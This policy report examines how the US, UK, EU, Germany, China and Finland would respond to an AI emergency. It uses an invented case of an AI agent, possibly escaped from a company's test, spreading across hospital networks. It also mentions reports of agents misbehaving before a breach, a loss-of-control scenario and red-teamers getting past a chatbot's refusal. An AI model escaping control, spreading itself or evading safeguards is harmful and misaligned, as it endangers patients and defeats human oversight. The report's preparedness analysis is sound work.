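In an invented example, staff at a hospital in Ohio find early on a Saturday that they cannot open patient records. An AI agent has broken into a company that manages computers for hospitals and is copying itself from one customer's network to the next. By noon, 60 hospitals in five states are turning ambulances away. Nobody knows whether a gang or a foreign state sent the agent, or whether it escaped from an AI company's test.

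The hospitals would probably notice first, because no federal agency watches their networks. If the agent had escaped from a test, its developer might know sooner, but no general federal law requires the developer to tell anyone. A California law requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

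The hospitals would have several places to call. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the rule that puts this into effect was overdue when 2026 began. The FBI also wants reports. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that CISA issued an alert about criminals' AI hacking tools on 30 November 2026, and that the FBI's director promoted his bureau's own six-step programme for victims a day later. CISA has recent practice, having responded to "numerous" attacks with such tools on federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

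Verification means working out what the intruder is and who controls it. CISA's specialists could examine infected computers, and the FBI could get a warrant for an AI company's records. CAISI's staff might recognise which model the agent was using, but someone would have to think to ask them. Hugging Face's experience suggests that responders should also arrange access in advance to AI models that won't refuse to analyse an attack.

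The FBI has the leading role on the assumption that there is a criminal to find. The main US hacking law generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and an AI company whose agent escapes by accident may not have had that intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use that law, consumer protection rules or new legislation against such companies. The FBI could still open an investigation while the facts were unclear. If it then found that the escape was an accident, the agencies would have to decide who would take over stopping the agent.

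### Declaring an emergency and choosing a lead

No US law provides for declaring an AI emergency as such. Officials would have to choose from several declarations designed for other purposes.

| Declaration | Who makes it | What it allows | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant incident, under a 2021 cyber law | Secretary of homeland security | CISA coordinates help to victims and can use a special fund | 120 days, renewable |
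| Public health emergency | Health secretary | Extra help for health services | 90 days, renewable |
| Emergency under the Stafford Act, the main disaster law | President, usually at a governor's request | Federal money, supplies and staff for states | None fixed |
| Grid security emergency | President | The energy secretary can give grid operators binding orders | 15 days per order, renewable |
| National emergency | President | Powers scattered across more than 100 laws | One year, renewable |

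In the example, the first declaration would suit the computer problem, and the second would suit the needs of the patients. If the president also declared an emergency, the health secretary could waive some rules that make it hard for hospitals to move patients. The energy secretary can order a power company to disconnect equipment during a grid emergency, but nobody can give a hospital's computer supplier an equivalent order.

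Each declaration also has its own lead official. CISA would lead on networks, the health department on patient care and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) on help to the states. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force could reasonably claim a role too, but Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that outside experts warned it could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

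CSET argues that the Department of Homeland Security should lead preparations for AI emergencies because it has expertise in emergency management and already coordinates the agencies responsible for each critical sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports a proposal to make AI a critical sector itself, with CISA as its lead agency. CISA would then have a standing relationship with AI companies before an emergency. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, also want clear federal accountability for AI risks to infrastructure.

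These arguments are convincing for the hospital example, where most of the work would be finding infected computers and getting services running. They are weaker if CISA does not have enough people left to do that work. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November the agency gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major threats, including CISA's own ability to respond. A frank assessment of that ability would be useful before an emergency, while there is still time to borrow staff from elsewhere.

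### Containment

Who could stop the agent would depend on where it was running. If it relied on a model on an AI company's servers, the company could cut it off. If the company was reluctant, the Commerce Department could try to force it to act by issuing an export-control order like the one it sent Anthropic in June. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* calls that the first time the federal government had directly intervened to switch off a leading AI system already on the market. But that order was about foreign users, and an order of that kind is poorly suited to stopping an attack on Ohio.

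An agent using a copied or downloaded model would be harder to stop, because no company could turn off every copy. If the copies were on rented servers, the cloud provider could close the accounts under its terms of service. No law clearly lets an official order the provider to do so immediately, although prosecutors could ask a judge for help.

The hospitals could disconnect any of their own computers that were running copies of the agent, but they might then have to stop treating some patients. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect equipment, but it can only advise hospitals. The FBI can get a warrant to access hacked computers remotely, and in 2021 it did so to remove malicious software from hundreds of private computers without first asking their owners. In that case it knew exactly what to remove, but an agent that changed its methods might be harder to identify. The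 FBI would also have to avoid damaging equipment that was keeping patients alive.

In 2025, RAND researchers examined three more drastic measures against an AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the internet, setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the first one. None looked reliable, and the first two would do enormous damage, including to the hospitals in the example. This makes it much more valuable to contain an agent early, while a company can still stop it by switching off its own servers.

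### Public information and recovery

Under PPD-41, federal responders generally leave it to the victim to tell the public and other affected companies. This encourages victims to ask for help, because they know the FBI will not immediately publicise their problems. It works badly when 60 hospitals are victims and each knows only its own part. Patients would need to know which emergency rooms were open, and governors could publish that list. Other hospitals would need to know which connections to cut, and CISA could send them that list. FEMA's alert system can reach most mobile phones in an area, but somebody would have to decide what the alert should say.

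Officials would also have to admit what they did not know. If they blamed a foreign state and then found that the agent had escaped from an American test, they could lose public trust and provoke a dispute with that state. They could tell people which services were affected without guessing at the cause.

Recovery would take much longer than containment. Ascension, a chain of about 140 hospitals, needed more than five weeks to restore its electronic records after an ordinary ransomware attack in May 2024. With an AI agent, technicians would also have to make sure no working copy remained before reconnecting the networks. Each hospital would decide for itself when to reconnect, so one that hurried could reinfect the others.

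After an emergency, somebody should investigate what went wrong. The government had a Cyber Safety Review Board for this purpose, with members from agencies and companies, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The technical report OpenAI published on the Hugging Face breach was quite candid, but a company should not be the only investigator of an accident it caused.

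### What troops may do at home

Congress passed the Posse Comitatus Act in 1878 to stop federal troops from acting as police. Anyone who wilfully uses the army, navy, marines, air force or space force to enforce the law can go to prison for up to two years, unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorised that use. The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against rebellions and in some cases where civil authorities can't or won't enforce the law.

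The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover the National Guard, a part-time force in each state, while it is under a governor's command. It applies once the president takes the Guard into federal service. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had broken the act by using troops in Los Angeles for police work such as controlling crowds. The government appealed.

Troops can lawfully do many other things in an emergency. A civilian agency normally sends a request to the Defense Department, which considers its legality, risk and cost, whether it could lead to the use of force, whether the job is appropriate for the military, and whether it would leave forces unready for other duties. To save lives or prevent great damage, a local commander can act without waiting for approval, but must reassess within 72 hours whether the help is still needed.

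In the hospital example, soldiers could bring generators, set up field hospitals and fly patients to other cities. Military specialists could help clean infected computers if the owners agreed. But the military could not search an AI company's offices for evidence or arrest its engineers.

The law is less clear on whether military hackers could break into private American computers to delete the agent. Police stop crimes and the military repels foreign attacks, but on the first day officials might not know which they were facing. Using an FBI warrant would be slower but legally much safer.

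Governors may be able to get help faster. In 2020 Vermont's governor sent National Guard cyber specialists to help the University of Vermont's hospital network after a ransomware attack. At the federal level, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2016 that the Defense Department had not made clear which of its commands would lead support to civilians after a cyberattack. The department issued interim rules the next year.

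### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed shows that the armed forces can help run an emergency programme while civilians make the scientific decisions. The US health and defence departments launched it in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, was its chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna ran its operations. Health officials still decided whether the vaccines were safe and effective, and they authorised the first two for emergency use that December.

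The military mainly contributed contracting and logistics. Army contracting staff negotiated many of the purchases, and Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories. Officials used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority over other customers for scarce supplies. The Defense Department also agreed to lend 16 people to check quality at two factories until the companies could hire their own.

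Responsibility was less clear once the vaccines left the factories. In September 2020 GAO recommended that the health department, with help from Defense, set a date for a national distribution plan that explained how agencies would coordinate with the states. In January 2021 it found that they had still not fully done so. States had meanwhile received fewer doses than they expected, and Perna publicly took the blame for the confusing forecasts. By 30 December the operation had delivered about 12 million doses, of which health workers had given only about 3 million. Reporting delays and the holidays explain part of the gap, and many local health departments lacked staff and money.

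In an AI emergency, the armed forces could similarly deliver thousands of clean computers to hospitals, which would then need technicians to install them. The government would also have much less time than Warp Speed's contracting officers, who had months. The agent in the example disabled 60 hospitals in a morning, so agencies would need to sign contracts for spare equipment, cloud capacity and technicians before an emergency.

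### Plans and exercises

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made one of the first detailed proposals for handling AI emergencies. They wanted regular government interviews with AI company staff, a hotline answered by people who understand AI, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power stations. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security officials. In one of their scenarios, a company lets AI do most of its research and gradually loses control of it, and some employees are worried but don't know whom to tell.

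The OpenAI case supports part of this proposal. People inside the company had seen agents misbehave weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so an inspector might have heard about it. But its staff did not think the June alarm justified stopping the test, and an inspector could have made the same mistake. A hotline would have helped only if somebody had realised there was something to report.

RAND's 2025 work on loss of control over AI found that companies and governments had no agreed warning signs or thresholds for raising the alarm, and recommended planning containment measures in advance. In a separate RAND exercise, players acting as senior US officials faced AI-driven cyberattacks on Los Angeles. They struggled to work out who was behind the attacks, and that uncertainty affected almost every other decision.

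Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each one. Some plans could stay confidential. In the hospital example, the cloud provider might plan to close suspicious accounts when CISA confirms an attack, while CISA might expect the provider to act first. The registry would reveal that each was waiting for the other.

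Companies would have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a firm promise could lose them money or bargaining power. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or lighter regulation, and making companies put down a deposit that they lose if they do not act. The deposit would make promises more believable, but it could encourage a company to argue that the trigger for its plan had not quite occurred, so somebody independent would have to decide whether it had.

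Exercises can expose such problems before a real emergency does. CISA ran its first AI incident exercise in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek, it covered threats to the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system or connected systems. After a second exercise, CISA published a guide in January 2025 on sharing information about AI incidents. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, has also run exercises and concludes that few organisations are prepared for AI failures (In-Q-Tel, 2026).

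The standard definition of a cybersecurity incident, a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, leaves out some possible AI emergencies. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler point out that an AI system could teach somebody to make a biological weapon without any such breach. Australia's existing arrangements would probably treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident, which would put the cybersecurity minister in charge and bring in the wrong experts. Grundy and Sadler want a separate plan that settles who can restrict a model, withdraw an AI service or ask a data centre to cut off computing power. The plan would also set up contacts with foreign AI companies, since most of the models Australians use come from abroad.

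A separate AI emergency plan would be most useful if someone misused AI in biology, or if an AI agent had escaped but not yet done damage. In an attack on hospital computers, it could create a second chain of command alongside the one in the cyber plan. The United States could instead add an AI annex to the cyber plan and give CAISI a defined role. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan favoured adding AI to existing response plans, but in May 2026 NIST staff were still "sketching the problem space" (Raunak and Cihon 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

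### Could emergency powers outlast the emergency?

Americans have good reason to worry that temporary powers will become permanent. A national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in effect. Obama declared another in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, and his successors have kept renewing it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, so ending one usually takes a two-thirds majority in both houses.

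A president could misuse an AI emergency to take control of a company that had criticised him or cut off a service his opponents used. The Communications Act already lets the president close or take over telephone and cable networks during a war or a threat of war, and lawyers have long argued over how far this extends to the internet. An AI agent of unknown origin would give him an excuse to claim there was a threat of war.

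Temporary arrangements do sometimes end, as when the Defense Department handed its vaccine work to the health department at the end of 2021 under an agreement with a fixed expiry date. Leaving officials without emergency powers may not protect anyone, because they may stretch other laws instead, as the Commerce Department arguably did with export law in June.

The law on grid emergencies is a better model because it covers particular companies and each order lasts only 15 days. But a time limit is weak if the same officials can keep extending it. In May 2025 the Energy Department used another emergency power to keep a Michigan coal plant open for 90 days, then repeatedly renewed the order. If Congress allowed officials to order an AI company or cloud provider to shut down a dangerous agent, it could let them act immediately but require a judge to approve any extension. Judges already do similar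 work when they approve FBI warrants to access hacked computers.

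## How the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and Finland divide the work

Britain keeps its AI testers in a civilian department, with close links to its signals intelligence agency. The European Union regulates AI companies but leaves defence and intelligence to its member states. In China, the Communist Party directs both civilian and military bodies. Finland trains officials, officers and company managers together for all kinds of emergencies, but has no known public body that tests the most advanced models.

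| | United Kingdom | European Union | China | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | AI Security Institute, with companies' consent | Developers, supervised by the European Commission | Developers, before they register with the internet regulator | Developers, under EU rules |
| Who holds secret knowledge? | GCHQ, other intelligence agencies and defence scientists | Member states | Ministry of State Security and the armed forces | Civilian and military intelligence services |
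| Who decides on release? | Companies | Companies, but the Commission can make them withdraw a model | Companies, but services for the public need the regulator's approval | As in the rest of the EU |
| Who leads in a crisis? | The ministry responsible, with support from the Cabinet Office | Member states, with EU coordination | Party leaders, through the government | The ministry responsible |
| What does the public see? | Many test results | The rules, but few of the developers' safety reports | Approved services, but few results on dangerous abilities | Strategies and general lessons from exercises |

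### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain launched the institute in November 2023 to research the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test leading models before and after release. They check whether the models will help with hacking or weapons, and look for signs that a model could escape human control. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm.

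The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. That is several times what CAISI, its American counterpart, receives. The institute can also pay more than the rest of the civil service, which has helped it recruit from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

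The institute relies on GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Ministry's scientists for secret knowledge. A former interim director of the institute had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Because the Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's cyber defenders and electronic spies work for the same agency, whereas their American equivalents, CISA and the NSA, belong to different departments. The British arrangement makes it easier to pass secrets to defenders. But when GCHQ finds a software flaw that it could use for spying, the main advocate for fixing the flaw is also part of GCHQ.

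The institute publishes much of its research and gives away its testing software, Inspect. Outside researchers can therefore check and reuse its methods, but they cannot see anything it tells ministers in secret.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the defence laboratory and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

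The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the defence partnership as a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that frontier models have weaknesses that could endanger national security. This warning is a good reason to be careful about using the models in defence, and for defence scientists to work with people who know how to test them.

The institute's research changed less than its new name suggests. In June 2026 it was still studying whether models behave as their makers intend, whether people can control them and how they influence users' opinions. Problems such as biased hiring software fell outside its remit, and ministers expect existing regulators to deal with them. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a minister's answer that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use".

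### Britain's dependence on voluntary access

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to see a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model within the previous month.

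The White House dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government said the institute was testing the latest models, after work with the developers and the US government.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants firmer arrangements. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the absence of any right to examine models, power to stop dangerous ones or duty to report incidents. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he feared that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone. The September dispute,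 in which Britain nearly lost this access, shows that it is fragile, but Britain had passed no such law at the time.

Ministers may still want a reserve power over AI companies. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October they proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Such a power would be hard to use against a company with no staff or servers in Britain. It would be easier to use against Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London.

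Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the need for AI expertise with the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Britain had only four inspectors at first, but they could enter a mill without its owner's permission, a power the institute lacks.

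In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) puts the institute in the same department as AI strategy and the drive to get civil servants to use AI. Favourable test results can now reach the prime minister quickly, but officials in a department that promotes AI may not welcome unfavourable ones.

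Parliament has had trouble questioning the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chairman complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed a July request until September and had then offered a date when members were away.

British plans for an AI emergency are also unfinished. Normally the ministry responsible for the affected service leads, ministers meet in the Cabinet Office's briefing rooms (COBR), and the National Cyber Security Centre handles the technical side of a cyberattack. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the centre and the institute are working out how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster than the crises governments usually plan for.

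### What the EU's AI Act leaves to member states

The EU has legal powers over AI companies that Britain lacks. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it refuses.

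Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The exemption follows from the EU's founding treaties, which make national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". France, for example, decides for itself how to test a targeting system and whether its intelligence officers may use a chatbot, although its constitution, human rights law and the laws of war still apply.

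The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use technology:

- If a company builds a drone-targeting system only for an army, the act does not apply.
- If it sells the same translation system to an army and to hospitals, the system must comply with the act, although the army's own use of it stays outside.
- If the army lends a surveillance system to the police, even temporarily, the act applies to the police use.
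- If an intelligence agency buys an ordinary chatbot, the maker keeps its duties towards civilian customers, but the agency does not acquire any.

The EU's AI Office supervises a frontier model on general sale even if armies also buy it. A special military version is harder to classify, because the military exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers AI "systems", while the duties on frontier developers apply to the "models" inside them.

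Civil-liberties groups fear that governments will call ordinary policing a matter of national security to escape the EU's AI Act. In 2020 the EU's top court limited similar claims, ruling that EU privacy law still applied when governments made telephone companies keep customers' data for security reasons. But the exemption in Article 2(3) of the AI Act explicitly covers private contractors, so that ruling may be less help against AI surveillance.

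The division also separates the AI Office from much of the knowledge it needs. The EU has no spy agency, and its intelligence analysts depend on what member states choose to send them. The Commission can compel a developer to give it access to a model, but it cannot make a national agency explain which answers about a nuclear weapon are dangerous. American testers work in the same government as the weapons designers but need companies' consent to test their models.

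### The 2025 preparedness strategy

The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy, published in March 2025, lists 30 main actions for dealing with threats ranging from floods to war. It proposes formal arrangements for who does what when civilian authorities need the armed forces, or when the armed forces need civilian help during an attack. It also proposes regular EU-wide exercises in which soldiers train with police, firefighters and health workers, and more investment in roads, stockpiles and technology that both civilians and the armed forces can use.

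The strategy is not a law, so member states keep command of their forces and decide how much to share. It contains no separate plan for an AI emergency. If an AI agent attacked hospitals in several countries, national governments would lead the response, and a network of their cybersecurity agencies would exchange information. The country holding the EU's rotating presidency would coordinate political decisions. The AI Office might learn the most from the developer, but it has no staff to send to hospitals.

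### Germany's new institute

Germany is trying to fill the gap between EU regulation and national secrets. On 8 June 2026 its National Security Council, which coordinates security policy across ministries, decided to set up an AI safety and security institute. According to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), the decision gained wider attention during a debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against Germany's financial sector. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute will assess AI risks and examine whether German laws are adequate for a crisis.

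Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute began in Berlin as a small joint operation of two civilian bodies, the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, point out that both bodies can enforce laws and that the Network Agency is central to German enforcement of the AI Act. A developer might therefore refuse to show the institute an unreleased model for fear that the agency would use the findings to request action from the European Commission.

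Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should share only general findings with the two regulators, and nothing about a particular developer. This would protect access, but it would be hard to defend if the institute found a serious danger in one company's model. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, and companies would want to know in advance how broad that exception was.

The institute's budget and permanent legal form are undecided. Most German proposals would give it between €60 million and €75 million a year, close to the British figure. Pralle and colleagues favour a government-owned company, which could pay specialists more than civil servants earn if parliament allowed this by law. Until the institute is fully working, Germany will depend heavily on what foreign testers choose to share.

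### Military-civil fusion in China

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology useful to the armed forces and military technology useful to the economy. President Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party created a commission to direct it, with Xi as chairman. Officials now use the phrase less often and speak of integrated national strategic capabilities.

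China's 2017 AI plan called for regular coordination between universities, companies and military suppliers, and for AI to support command decisions, war games and weapons. An intelligence law passed the same year requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Since 2021, companies that learn of a security flaw in their products have had to report it to the industry ministry within two days.

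The documents do not show how often officials use these powers, so outsiders have to infer it. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that reported flaws also reach the Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad. If so, China has settled the conflict between repairing flaws and exploiting them partly by telling its spies about them early. The American equities process at least requires agencies to argue for keeping a flaw secret, although it has large exceptions.

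Writers disagree about how far China's military-civil fusion policy has drawn private companies into military work. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in 2021 that American officials often mistook Chinese aspirations for achievements, and that bureaucracy and established state-owned suppliers kept many private firms out. In 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 public notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts, about three-quarters reported no state ownership.

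Newer evidence suggests that private firms now play a substantial part. But public notices leave out secret contracts, and a count of suppliers does not show who got the most important work. A contract also does not prove that the Communist Party forced a company to cooperate. American AI companies also sell to the US armed forces, although Anthropic could refuse some uses and challenge the government in court. A Chinese company would have much less chance of doing either openly.

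### Testing and emergency planning in China

Chinese developers must assess a chatbot and register it with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. A 2024 technical standard called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those asked. The risks include discrimination and privacy violations, but political content comes first. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore pass if it avoids forbidden subjects. The rules also exempt research models that a company does not offer to the public.

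Some Chinese researchers test for more dangerous abilities. Several universities and state-backed laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment found that the association mainly represented China abroad and had no clear mandate to test models for the government.

Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based research organisation, notes that China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Under the plan, the Communist Party has overall leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, organises the response. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the party's leaders that China needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies.

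China's single party leadership could order a cloud provider, a regulator and the army to act together without first settling who had the authority. That might be an advantage if an AI agent were spreading quickly. But local officials have reasons to hide bad news from the people who control their careers. In early 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease later named COVID-19. An engineer who noticed an AI agent misbehaving might also hesitate to report it, and Chinese journalists would have little freedom to expose a delay.

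### Finland's comprehensive security model

Finland expects the whole of society to help keep essential services running in a crisis. Its Security Strategy for Society, which the government renewed in January 2025, divides the work into seven vital functions, including defence, internal security, the economy and people's ability to cope mentally. Each ministry prepares for emergencies in its own field and leads the response if one happens. A Security Committee of senior officials and officers coordinates the preparations but does not take command.

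Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, a civilian body, manages stockpiles and runs groups in which competing companies plan for shortages together. Since 1961 the armed forces have run national defence courses, where members of parliament, company directors, journalists and heads of voluntary groups study security alongside officers for several weeks. Participants learn whom to call in a crisis and what that person can lawfully do.

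Finland's armed forces can help civilian authorities on request. In spring 2020, when the government closed off the region around Helsinki to slow COVID-19, conscripts helped the police at roadblocks while the police remained in charge. In an attack like the hypothetical one on Ohio's hospitals, the health ministry would similarly lead on patient care, with technical help from the civilian cyber centre.

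Joint planning did not prevent some failures in Finland. In April 2020 the supply agency bought millions of face masks that turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals, and its head resigned. Later that year Finns learned that a hacker had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a private psychotherapy company with very weak security. A national network gives little protection when a company providing an essential service neglects basic security and nobody checks.

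Finland's model covers AI only partly. Large cyber exercises already bring companies and public authorities together, and the transport and communications agency coordinates national supervision under the EU's AI Act. But Finland has no publicly known institute for testing frontier models or separate plan for an escaped AI agent. It could probably organise a good response to an attack by one, but it would rely on foreign governments and companies to warn it and explain what the agent could do.

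### Design, size, law and threat

Some of these arrangements would be hard to copy because they depend on national circumstances. Finland shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, which invaded it in 1939, and most Finnish men do military service. Finns therefore have strong reasons to accept joint training, and their decision-makers are few enough to know one another. The United States has about 60 times Finland's population and 50 state governments, so a course for a few hundred leaders a year would reach a much smaller share of its decision-makers. It could still reach the few dozen people who run frontier AI companies and the agencies that deal with them.

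The EU separates regulation from intelligence because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission could hire more testers, but it could take over national security only if every member state approved a treaty change. Member states can voluntarily share more secrets with the AI Office.

Britain has difficulty getting models mainly because the leading companies are based abroad. A right of access would help with companies that operate in Britain, but it would not stop Washington from putting pressure on American ones. Germany and Finland have even less influence on their own, although as EU members they benefit from the Commission's power over a much larger market.

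The British institute's pay, freedom to publish and links with GCHQ are design choices that other governments could adopt without sharing Britain's history or size, and Germany is already copying some of them. Finland's rule that the responsible ministry stays in charge when soldiers arrive is also a choice, and it fits well with American limits on military policing. China's fast chain of command is a choice too, but it comes from one-party rule, so a democracy could not adopt it without giving up the courts and legislatures that restrain its security bodies.
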